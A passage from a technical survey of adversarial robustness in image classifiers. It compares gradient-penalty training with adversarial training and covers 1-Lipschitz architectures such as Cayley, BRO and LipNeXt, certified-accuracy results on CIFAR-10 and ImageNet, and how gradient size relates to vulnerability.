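| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

The stronger penalty nearly matched adversarial training at 2/255 in half the time, but at 8/255 it was 5 to 13 percentage points behind. It did better in the L2 norm, where successful perturbations had an average length of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the network adversarially trained at 8/255. The L2 comparison gives the penalty an advantage, because the adversarial training was against L∞ attacks.

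On ImageNet, the stronger penalty raised a ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the five highest scores) from 9.8% to 47.2% under L∞ attacks of size 2/255. At 8/255, accuracy was only 4.1%. Finlay and Oberman trained with an L2 penalty, which does not match L∞ attacks, and had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison.

Finlay and Oberman's estimate of the linearization error, described earlier, implied that the strongly penalized CIFAR-10 network would have an accuracy of at least 44.7% at 8/255, but the attacks reduced its accuracy to 41.3%.

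They obtained genuine certificates by applying randomized smoothing to a penalized network. At an L2 radius of 0.5, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 37%, compared with 8% for a smoothed undefended network. Cohen and colleagues had reached 43% by training with noise, and Salman and colleagues 57% by adding adversarial training. At a radius of 1, the penalized network's certified accuracy was only 10%, the same as that of a classifier that always predicts one class.

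### A smooth network on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a Swin transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers with smooth activations. They started from a pretrained network and trained it for 100 epochs on unperturbed images to minimize

0.8 ℓ(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁,

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Dividing the formula by 0.8 shows that the penalty has 1.5 times the weight of the first-order loss increase at 4/255. To first order, the network therefore trains against an attack of size 6/255.

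The table compares it with ordinary training and with adversarial training that uses three PGD steps per image. The attacked accuracies were measured under AutoAttack in the L∞ norm.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

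Training with the penalty took 63% as long as adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes through the network per batch for the penalty and eight for adversarial training, which needs a forward and a backward pass for each attack step and another pair for the weight update.

The gap between the two methods grows with the radius, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255, as expected if the first-order estimate becomes less accurate with distance. But the adversarial training was tuned to 4/255, and training at a smaller radius might have widened the gap at that radius. A heavier penalty raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy to about 76.2%.

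The penalized network also passed several checks for masking:

- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08.
- Perturbations made for the adversarially trained network left 63.6% accuracy, while 100 steps of PGD on the penalized network's own gradients left about 54%.
- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as ε increased.

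These checks make masking an unlikely explanation for most of the result, but they don't prove that the network is robust on the 51.6% of images where the attacks failed. Its certified accuracy at 4/255 remains unknown.

Single-step adversarial training failed on the same architecture, although it matches the gradient penalty to first order. By epoch 57, a network trained on FGSM examples had 52% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.8% under PGD. Its loss was low at the end point of the single step, but not along the way or at nearby points. Training with the gradient penalty did not cause this collapse.

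On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained with the penalty had 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.1% for adversarial training. But its clean accuracy was higher, at 77.7% against 69.8%.

### ReLU and smooth activations

To find out why earlier penalties had done worse, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues changed only the activation function. They replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, which are smooth functions of similar shape. This reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained each network, including the original ReLU version, for three epochs. They then gave each one 50 epochs of penalized or adversarial training. Accuracy under attack is again measured with AutoAttack at 4/255.

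| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Changing ReLU to GeLU raised attacked accuracy by 23 points with the penalty but by only 1 point with adversarial training.

One reason is that the gradient of a smooth function changes gradually, so its value at a data point gives information about nearby points. But in a ReLU network, the gradient can jump at the next kink, however close that is to the data point.

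Suppose the loss is flat at a data point, but a ReLU switches on at a distance of 0.01 and gives the loss a slope of 50 from there. The loss then rises by 1 within a distance of 0.03, but the gradient at the data point is zero, so the penalty does nothing to reduce the slope. Now suppose the kink is smoothed so that the slope rises gradually as 50/(1 + e^(−z/w)), where z is the position relative to the old kink and w is the width of the transition. With a width of 0.01, the slope at the data point (z = −0.01) is about 13, and the penalty can change the weights that cause it. With a width of 0.001, the slope there is only 0.002, so the penalty has almost no effect. Smoothing therefore helps only if the transition is wide enough to reach the data point.

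Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues emphasize that the penalty is hard to optimize in a ReLU network. It depends on the gradient, which is discontinuous in such a network, so gradient descent may not reduce it. The experiment supports this explanation more directly than the idea that the network became flat at the data but steep nearby, because such a network could have kept its clean accuracy, and the ReLU network's clean accuracy collapsed. They also found that a non-adaptive optimizer or a high initial learning rate caused similar collapses in smooth networks.

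Finlay and Oberman's results show that gradient penalties can work with ReLU. Their finite difference compares the loss at two points, so it can reflect a kink between them, which may have helped.

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that adversarial training works best when the activation's largest second derivative is between 4 and 10, so the smoothest activation isn't necessarily the best. That derivative is about 0.8 for GeLU and 0.5 for SiLU. It is an open question whether gradient penalties have the same optimum.

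Kinks also limit a method related to the gradient penalty. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalizes the network's sensitivity along a few directions derived from the pattern of active neurons at the clean input. On inputs with 784 values, seven directions accounted for about two thirds of the effect of adversarial perturbations. Training took less computation than three-step adversarial training. But the directions stop being valid once a perturbation crosses many activation boundaries, and multi-step adversarial training was substantially better at large radii.

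### What the gradient at the data leaves out

A smooth activation does not make a network robust by itself. The ordinary Swin transformer was smooth too, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the mean loss gradient and the mean curvature, in the L2 norm, at 3,200 validation images:

| Training | Mean gradient norm | Mean curvature | Accuracy at 4/255 |
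|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 | about 1,000,000 | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.31 | 0.75 | 56.1% |

The penalized and adversarially trained networks have the same average gradient at the data and almost the same average curvature, but their accuracies differ by 4.5 points. The average gradient therefore cannot explain the remaining difference.

The two networks differ more away from the data. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the gradient norm along the straight line from each of 1,000 images to its perturbed version. It rose in both networks, but faster in the penalized one, whose curvature also increased sharply just outside the data. The researchers suggest that the penalized network may have overfitted to the clean images, becoming flatter there than in the surrounding region.

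Applying the penalty at perturbed images gives some support to this explanation. Ten further epochs with the penalty at images with Gaussian noise raised accuracy from 51.7% to 52.0%. One epoch with the penalty at adversarial images raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 56.1% to 56.5%. Both gains are small, and the higher accuracy in the second case comes mostly from the earlier adversarial training.

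The direction of the gradient also seems to matter. In another experiment, they trained a Swin transformer so that the gradients of its class scores lined up with the edges in each image, without penalizing the gradients' size. Accuracy at 4/255 was 35.0%, well below the 51.6% from the gradient penalty but far above zero.

### Penalizing curvature and nonlinearity

Other training methods act on the change in the gradient near the data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed a curvature penalty in 2018, and Qin and colleagues proposed training for local linearity in 2019. In 2023, Rocamora and colleagues used a simple measure of nonlinearity to prevent the collapse of single-step adversarial training. It takes two random perturbations η₁ and η₂ of the same image and a random weight α between 0 and 1, and averages the square of

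αℓ(x + η₁) + (1 − α)ℓ(x + η₂) − ℓ(x + αη₁ + (1 − α)η₂).

This measure is zero if the loss is linear around x. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used it to compare their three Swin transformers, with perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel. The average was 0.0036 for the ordinary network, 0.000019 for the penalized one and 0.000008 for the adversarially trained one. The penalized network's average was more than twice that of the adversarially trained one, although their mean gradients are equal and their mean curvatures differ by only about 5%.

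Curvature also affects how stable explanations of a network's predictions are. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) treats adversarial training and smoother activations as two ways to reduce curvature, but it studies whether explanations, rather than predictions, survive an attack.

Penalizing curvature at sampled points does not lead to certificates, unlike Singla and Feizi's penalty on an upper bound on the curvature, computed from the weights.

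## Training experiments: networks built to a Lipschitz bound

Networks can also be certified if their design bounds the Lipschitz constant before training. The usual design makes every layer 1-Lipschitz, so no layer increases the distance between two inputs. The product of the layer constants is then at most 1, and a single run of the network gives a certified L2 radius of M(x)/√2. With generated training images, such networks have reached 82% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 36/255 (0.141). On ImageNet they have reached 41%.

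### Layers that preserve length

A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if the largest singular value of its weight matrix is at most 1. Dividing the matrix by its largest singular value achieves this, but the other singular values are then below 1, so the layer shrinks the corresponding directions. If each of 30 layers shrinks the direction that matters by 10%, only 4% of a change in the input reaches the scores. The bound of 1 is still valid, but the certified radii are about 24 times smaller than the bound would allow.

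Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because all their singular values are 1, so they preserve the length of every vector. *LipSSD* (2026), which builds a 1-Lipschitz object detector, keeps all singular values close to 1 because smaller ones also weaken the gradients used in training.

The ReLU activation is 1-Lipschitz, but it shortens vectors by setting negative values to zero. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts the values in pairs and so keeps the vector's length. For example, MaxMin turns (−1, 3) into (3, −1), while ReLU gives (0, 3).

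Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to make the weights orthogonal: putting the constraint in the training loss, in the formula for the weights, or in the optimizer.

### A penalty towards orthogonal weights

Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks in 2017. Their training objective includes the penalty

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²

for each weight matrix W, which is zero when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that gradient descent on this term, with the right step size, is the same as a known algorithm for turning a matrix into an orthogonal one. Each step replaces a singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.

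Running this algorithm to convergence after every weight update would take too long, so training includes only a few steps of it. The gradient of the classification loss also keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality, so the finished network is only close to orthogonal. Even if the largest singular value is only 1.02 in each of 30 layers, the product of the layers' norms is 1.81. A certificate therefore requires an upper bound on each layer's norm after training.

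### Weights that are orthogonal by construction

A parameterization computes the weight matrix from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives a 1-Lipschitz matrix, so gradient descent can change the parameters freely.

Trockman and Kolter used the Cayley transform in 2021. It starts from any square matrix θ and forms A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, which means that transposing it reverses its sign. The weight matrix is

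W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

W preserves length. Because A is skew-symmetric, v·Av equals its own negative for any vector v, so v and Av are perpendicular. By Pythagoras's theorem, v + Av and v − Av have the same length. That length is zero only if v is zero, so I + A has an inverse and we can write every input x as (I + A)v for some v. The layer maps x to (I − A)v, which has the same length as x.

For example, let A have rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0). The formula gives a W with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), a rotation by 53 degrees. Replacing 0.5 with 1 gives a rotation by 90 degrees, but no finite value gives 180 degrees. In general, as Luo and colleagues note, the Cayley transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue.

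The matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + ½A² + …, is also orthogonal for every skew-symmetric A, and it does reach a rotation by 180 degrees. However, software has to truncate the series. If the off-diagonal entries of the two-by-two matrix are ±a, stopping after ½A² stretches every vector by a factor of √(1 + a⁴/4). This factor is 1.008 for a = 0.5 and 1.118 for a = 1, so the layer is no longer 1-Lipschitz.

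Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, discuss approximation errors in two earlier methods. SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) truncates the exponential series, and LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) approximates a matrix square root by iteration. LOT's matrices were still not orthogonal after 50 iterations from a common random starting point.

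Their own block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer needs neither a series nor an iteration. Its formula is

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has fewer columns than rows. This matrix reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged, so it preserves length. A single BRO layer can represent only reflections of this kind, but a deep network combines many of them. In one test on CIFAR-100, training with LOT took 4.7 times as long as training with BRO.

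A convolution applies one small kernel at every position in an image, and making the kernel orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. But if the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform splits the convolution into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency. Applying the Cayley or BRO formula to each of these matrices makes the convolution orthogonal. Each such layer then has to compute a Fourier transform and its inverse, both in training and in use.

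### An optimizer that keeps the weights orthogonal

The optimizer can also start with orthogonal matrices and make only updates that keep them orthogonal. Suppose W is the two-by-two identity matrix and the loss gradient G has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). An ordinary step of size 0.1 replaces W with W − 0.1G, which shrinks every vector to 91% of its length.

The alternative keeps only the skew-symmetric part of WᵀG, which here is the matrix A with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and replaces W with W exp(−0.1A). The result is a rotation by 0.1 radians. The update follows the part of the gradient that changes the angle and discards the part that would change lengths.

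Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use this method to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Because the updates are small, they need only a few terms of the exponential series, and computing these adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. For the smallest updates they stop after the ½A² term, which leaves a stretching error of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per step. To keep these errors from accumulating, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

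This optimizer works on matrices, not convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It moves a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of four directions, and orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after each shift. Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

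LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, not just of the certifier.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

The certified radii of a 1-Lipschitz network can still be too small to be useful. Multiplying all the network's scores by 0.01 leaves it 1-Lipschitz and changes no prediction, but makes every certified radius a hundred times smaller. Training therefore has to reward margins above √2 ε, the level needed for a certificate of radius ε.

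The most direct reward is the hinge loss max(0, √2 ε − M), which is zero once the input has its certificate. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proposed a smooth version in 2018 under the name Lipschitz-margin training. Prach and Lampert later added a temperature t. With two classes, their loss is

t log(1 + e^((m − M)/t)),

where m is the required margin, typically √2 ε. As t approaches zero, this becomes the hinge loss. A larger t also rewards margins well above m, which helps certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

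GloRo, the method by Leino and colleagues discussed in the section on computed bounds, adds an extra class to the network's output. The extra class's score is the second-highest score plus √2 Lε. In the earlier example, L = 1 and the two highest scores are 3.1 and 2.4. At ε = 0.141, the extra class scores 2.6, which is below 3.1, so the input is certified. At ε = 0.5, it scores 3.107, which is above 3.1, so the input is not certified. Ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes, including the extra one, therefore trains the network to make certifiable predictions. A later variant called EMMA adjusts the required margins for each image, so that training concentrates on the rival classes that are close.

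Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network has limited capacity, so training should not use that capacity on images whose margins are already large. In their experiments, no training image had a margin above 2.0, even when the loss rewarded margins more strongly. Their logit annealing loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting 2 from its score. With two classes and their temperature of 0.75, this factor is 0.65 at a margin of 0.2, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.03 at a margin of 2.

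The gains from this loss are moderate. The table shows a small 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy at three L2 radii.

| Loss | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.5% | 62.1% | 44.8% | 29.2% |
| Logit annealing | 76.9% | 63.4% | 47.2% | 32.6% |

Plain cross-entropy already produces useful certificates here. It keeps falling appreciably until margins reach several units, and a 1-Lipschitz network cannot reduce it by scaling up its scores. The specialized loss helped more on harder data sets. In BRONet, the larger network that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, the specialized loss raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 17.5% to 19.6% on ImageNet but lowered it from 43.0% to 42.5% on CIFAR-10.

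### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In 2024, Prach, Brau, Buttazzo and Lampert compared the memory use, speed and certified accuracy of different 1-Lipschitz layers. They report that layers with a residual term did better, but they do not name one best layer because the choice depends on the available memory, the architecture and the radius.

A comparison by Lai and colleagues suggests that the type of layer explains little of the progress since 2021. They put seven kinds of layer into the same architecture and trained them with the same loss and the same generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The Cayley layer reached 77.7%, just 0.6 points below BRO, although the original Cayley network had been 9.2 points behind BRONet. (The comparison isn't perfectly even, because memory limits allowed only two LOT layers and six Cayley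 layers, compared with twelve BRO layers.)

The next table gives published L2 results for complete networks on CIFAR-10. AOL uses almost-orthogonal layers, and LiResNet penalizes an estimate of the Lipschitz constant during training.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
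| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

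Among the networks trained without generated images, AOL is still the best at a radius of 108/255, but its clean accuracy is the lowest in the table. Such trade-offs make comparisons at a single radius misleading.

On ImageNet, LipNeXt with two billion parameters has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, has a certified accuracy of 37.6% at the same radius, or 40.7% when trained with generated images. LipNeXt, which is about 23 times larger, leads by 3.6 points when neither network uses generated images and by 0.5 points when only BRONet does.

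LipNeXt's lead is larger at an L2 radius of 1, where its certified accuracy is 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. But that LiResNet has only 51 million parameters, and Hu and colleagues give no BRONet result at this radius. They trained a separate LipNeXt for this radius, which lowered clean accuracy by 16 points, to 41.0%.

Even at the smaller radius, LipNeXt's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 27 points below the 84.2% of the ordinary Swin transformer in the previous section. The gap has nearly closed on CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt with generated images reaches 92.7%, compared with 95.6% for Finlay and Oberman's ordinary network.

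### More parameters and more data

Larger networks help only if there are enough training images. When Hu and colleagues widened LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels on a 400-class subset of ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. On CIFAR-10, however, when they trained without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, although clean accuracy rose. They attribute the drop to overfitting on a small data set.

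Images generated by diffusion models reduce this problem. Lai and colleagues added four million of them to the 50,000 real training images of CIFAR-10, and BRONet's certified accuracy rose by 7.7 points at 36/255 and by 12.0 points at 108/255. On ImageNet, it rose by 3.1 points at 36/255 with two million generated images. Some training settings also changed, so the images may not account for the whole gain.

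According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found in 2025 that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with the logarithm of the training set's size, rising by about 5% each time the set doubles.

If that rule applied equally to generated images, going from 50,000 to 4.05 million images, more than six doublings, would add about 30 percentage points. BRONet gained only 8 to 12. Generated images may help less than real ones, or the rule may not hold over such a wide range. The two experiments also used different networks, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

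### Weak robustness or a loose proof

Certified accuracy can be low because attacks succeed or because the certificates underestimate the network's robustness. Lai and colleagues provide evidence on this by attacking a BRONet with AutoAttack at the same L2 radii as its certificates. The network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.1%.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Undecided |
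|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

At 108/255, certified accuracy is 40.7 points below clean accuracy. Successful attacks account for 18.5 of these points, which reflect a real lack of robustness. The other 22.2 points come from correctly classified inputs that were neither certified nor successfully attacked, so their robustness remains undecided.

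The table also gives a rough upper estimate of how loose the certificates are. Accuracy under attack is 62.6% at 108/255, and interpolating between the rows gives the same certified accuracy at about 54/255, half the radius. Stronger attacks would reduce this factor of two. By comparison, the layer product for ordinary deep networks can be too large by many orders of magnitude, so designing the layers for a tight bound has removed most of the looseness.

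### L∞ attacks

Networks with an L2 bound give poor certificates for L∞ attacks. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 2/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of 2√3072/255, or about 111/255. BRONet's certified accuracy is 42.5% at an L2 radius of 108/255, so its L2 certificates guarantee slightly less than 42.5% accuracy against L∞ attacks of size 2/255.

Lai and colleagues compare BRONet with networks trained specifically for L∞ certificates. The training methods for those networks build on interval bound propagation, which computes a range of possible values for every neuron. The table shows the comparison on CIFAR-10. BRONet's certified accuracy at 2/255 is derived from its L2 result.

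| L∞ radius | BRONet, under attack | BRONet, certified | Best L∞ method, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 68.8% | below 42.5% | 62.7% |
| 8/255 | 21.0% | not reported | 35.3% |

At 2/255, BRONet may be as robust as the other networks, since its accuracy under attack exceeds their certified accuracy. Its own certified accuracy there is low at least partly because the proof uses the wrong norm. At 8/255, BRONet is less robust than the best L∞ method, because attacks reduce its accuracy to 21.0%, below the 35.3% that the other method guarantees.

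Adversarial training and the gradient penalty also do better than BRONet at 8/255, but they don't guarantee robustness. The two ResNet-18 networks in the previous section kept about 40% accuracy under AutoAttack, though their clean accuracy was lower than BRONet's 81.6%.

### What 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

It isn't obvious whether a 1-Lipschitz network can represent every 1-Lipschitz function. Anil and colleagues' proof for GroupSort networks, mentioned earlier, relies on two properties of a family of 1-Lipschitz functions. First, the family must contain the pointwise maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Second, for any two points and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, the family must contain a function that takes those values at those points.

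With these properties, we can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function f on a closed and bounded set:

1. Fix a point x. For every other point y, choose a member of the family that agrees with f at both x and y. Near y, this member is at most slightly below f.
2. The maximum of finitely many such members is nowhere more than slightly below f, and it still equals f at x.
3. Repeat this for different points x and take the minimum of finitely many of the resulting functions. This minimum is close to f everywhere.

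Sorting activations such as GroupSort provide the maxima and minima. ReLU networks can't use the same argument directly, but residual layers offer another route. One example is the convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier and colleagues, which computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

In one dimension, with W = −1 and b = 0, this is x + 2 ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. The slope is 1 where the ReLU is inactive and −1 where it is active, so the layer is exactly 1-Lipschitz. The earlier ReLU network for |x| had a layer product of 2. This illustrates why Murari and colleagues could prove their approximation result for residual ReLU networks.

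These theorems show that a suitable network exists, but they don't establish how large it has to be or whether training will find it. The gains from wider versions of LipNeXt suggest that network size was one of the practical limits on ImageNet.

### Attention layers

An example with two tokens (the pieces into which a transformer divides its input) shows why standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. Let the tokens be single numbers, x₁ and x₂. In the simplest attention layer, with all weights equal to 1, the output for the first token is

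p x₁ + (1 − p) x₂, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−x₁(x₁ − x₂))).

At x₁ = 0, the slope of this output with respect to x₁ is ½ + x₂²/4, which is 25.5 for x₂ = 10 and about 2,500 for x₂ = 100. Changing x₁ changes the relative weight of the two tokens, and this affects the output more when the tokens are farther apart.

The slope is finite if the inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) cites a bound by Castin and colleagues for inputs in a ball of fixed radius, and argues that this restriction matters little in practice because real inputs are bounded. Pixel values are bounded too, so an image transformer can have a finite constant. But certification also requires the constant to be small relative to the margins.

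Limiting the length of the vectors entering an attention layer is one way to keep the layer's Lipschitz constant small. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that the core attention operation has a Lipschitz constant of at most max(1, ‖v‖ max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)), where q, k and v are its query, key and value inputs. The operation is therefore 1-Lipschitz if these vectors have length 1, but the bound rises to 9 if they have length 3. Standard layer normalization cannot safely impose such a limit, because its slope grows without bound as the variation within a token approaches zero.

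Other designs change the attention layer. Kim and colleagues replaced the product of tokens with a negative squared distance, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but their bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds attention layers that move each token by a small step. These layers are 1-Lipschitz on a bounded region if the step size suits that region, so each layer's inputs must stay within the region its step size was chosen for. LipNeXt avoids this problem by using fixed shifts instead of attention to combine information from different parts of an image.

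## Measurements: gradient size and vulnerability across trained models

Image classifiers that withstand attacks usually have much smaller average gradients than those that don't. The association is strong when ordinary networks are compared with adversarially trained ones, but weaker and sometimes reversed among networks trained to be robust. Local Lipschitz constants, sampled maxima and products of layer norms can each rank models differently, partly because robustness also depends on accuracy and margin size.

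### Six public ImageNet models

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the loss gradients of six publicly available networks on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The networks were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-50 and two Swin transformers, the base-size Swin-B and the larger Swin-L. Gradient size is measured in the L1 norm, the dual of the L∞ norm that limits the attacks to size 4/255. The last two columns give the mean gradient norm on images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and on all other images.

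| Network | Training | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Accuracy, PGD | Mean gradient | PGD failed | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.25% | 3,013 | 0.030 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 35.0% | 40.0% | 57 | 12 | 87 |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 0.0% | 2.8% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 56.2% | 59.3% | 37 | 11 | 76 |
| Swin-L | Ordinary | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
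| Swin-L | Adversarial | 59.6% | 61.3% | 34 | 7 | 76 |

Each adversarially trained network has a mean gradient 53 to 104 times smaller than the network of the same architecture trained without adversarial examples. Across all six networks, the rank correlation between mean gradient and accuracy under AutoAttack is −0.94, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking.

That figure mostly reflects the difference between two training methods. Among the three ordinary networks, Swin-B has the largest mean gradient but the highest accuracy under PGD. Among the three adversarially trained networks, those with smaller gradients have higher accuracy under attack. However, these networks also differ in architecture and clean accuracy, and three models are too few to separate the effects.

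### Surviving images within one model

Within each model, gradients are much smaller on the images where PGD failed than on the rest. On the adversarially trained Swin-B, they average 11 where PGD failed and 76 on the other images. But those other images include ones that the network misclassified before any attack, which make up 23.1% of all images. PGD caused errors on only a further 17.6%.

Misclassified images tend to have large loss gradients because they lack the factor that shrinks the gradient when a prediction is confident and correct. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network's gradients were mostly large on these images. The difference between 11 and 76 therefore partly reflects whether the network classified the images correctly. A better test of whether gradients predict vulnerability would compare only images that the network classifies correctly.

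The smallest mean in the table, 0.030, is for the ordinary ResNet-50, one of the least robust networks, and comes from only 25 images, or 0.25% of the sample. High confidence could explain such a small value, since in the two-class formula a margin slope of 3,000 gives a loss gradient of 0.030 at a margin of about 11.5. Because of gradient masking, PGD is also more likely to fail on images with such small gradients, whether or not they are robust.

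These 25 images were not robust, since AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Adding just one image with a gradient norm of 3,021 would raise their mean gradient norm from 0.030 to 116.

A gradient of a given size does not indicate the same vulnerability in different models. Images that survived PGD on the ordinary Swin-B had a mean gradient size of 546, seven times the mean for images that did not survive on the adversarially trained Swin-B.

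### A smaller mean with less robustness

The mean gradient can also rank two robust networks in the wrong order. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the adversarially trained Swin transformer with their most robust gradient-penalized one. The adversarially trained network had a slightly higher mean gradient but was more robust under AutoAttack.

The two networks differ most on images they misclassify, where the penalized network has many more small gradients. Flattening the loss around a misclassified image lowers the average gradient but cannot raise accuracy under attack, because the prediction is already wrong.

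The adversarially trained network also has more gradient entries very close to zero, mostly in the green colour channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether this mattered by doubling the penalty on the green channel. Accuracy under attack fell slightly, from 51.7% to 51.4%, so the near-zero entries may not be what makes the network more robust.

### Local constants and accuracy

A local Lipschitz constant should predict vulnerability better than the gradient at the data, because it covers the whole ball that an attacker can reach. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) estimated local smoothness for several training methods. Adversarial training, robust self-training (which adds unlabelled images) and TRADES (which penalizes changes in the predicted probabilities under attack) produced the networks that were smoothest around the data,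 and these were also the most robust.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether networks could be vulnerable because images of different classes are too close together. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, nearly seven times the usual L∞ attack size of 0.031. In SVHN, the house-number data set, the minimum is 0.094, about three times the attack size, excluding three duplicate or noisy images. Robust classification requires a separation of just over twice the attack size, so overlapping classes do not explain why networks are vulnerable on these images.

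Local smoothness can still fail to predict accuracy under attack. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, used TRADES to train 34-layer residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. They estimated a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant of the loss by taking the largest L1 gradient norm over ten attack steps. Wider networks generally had larger local constants.

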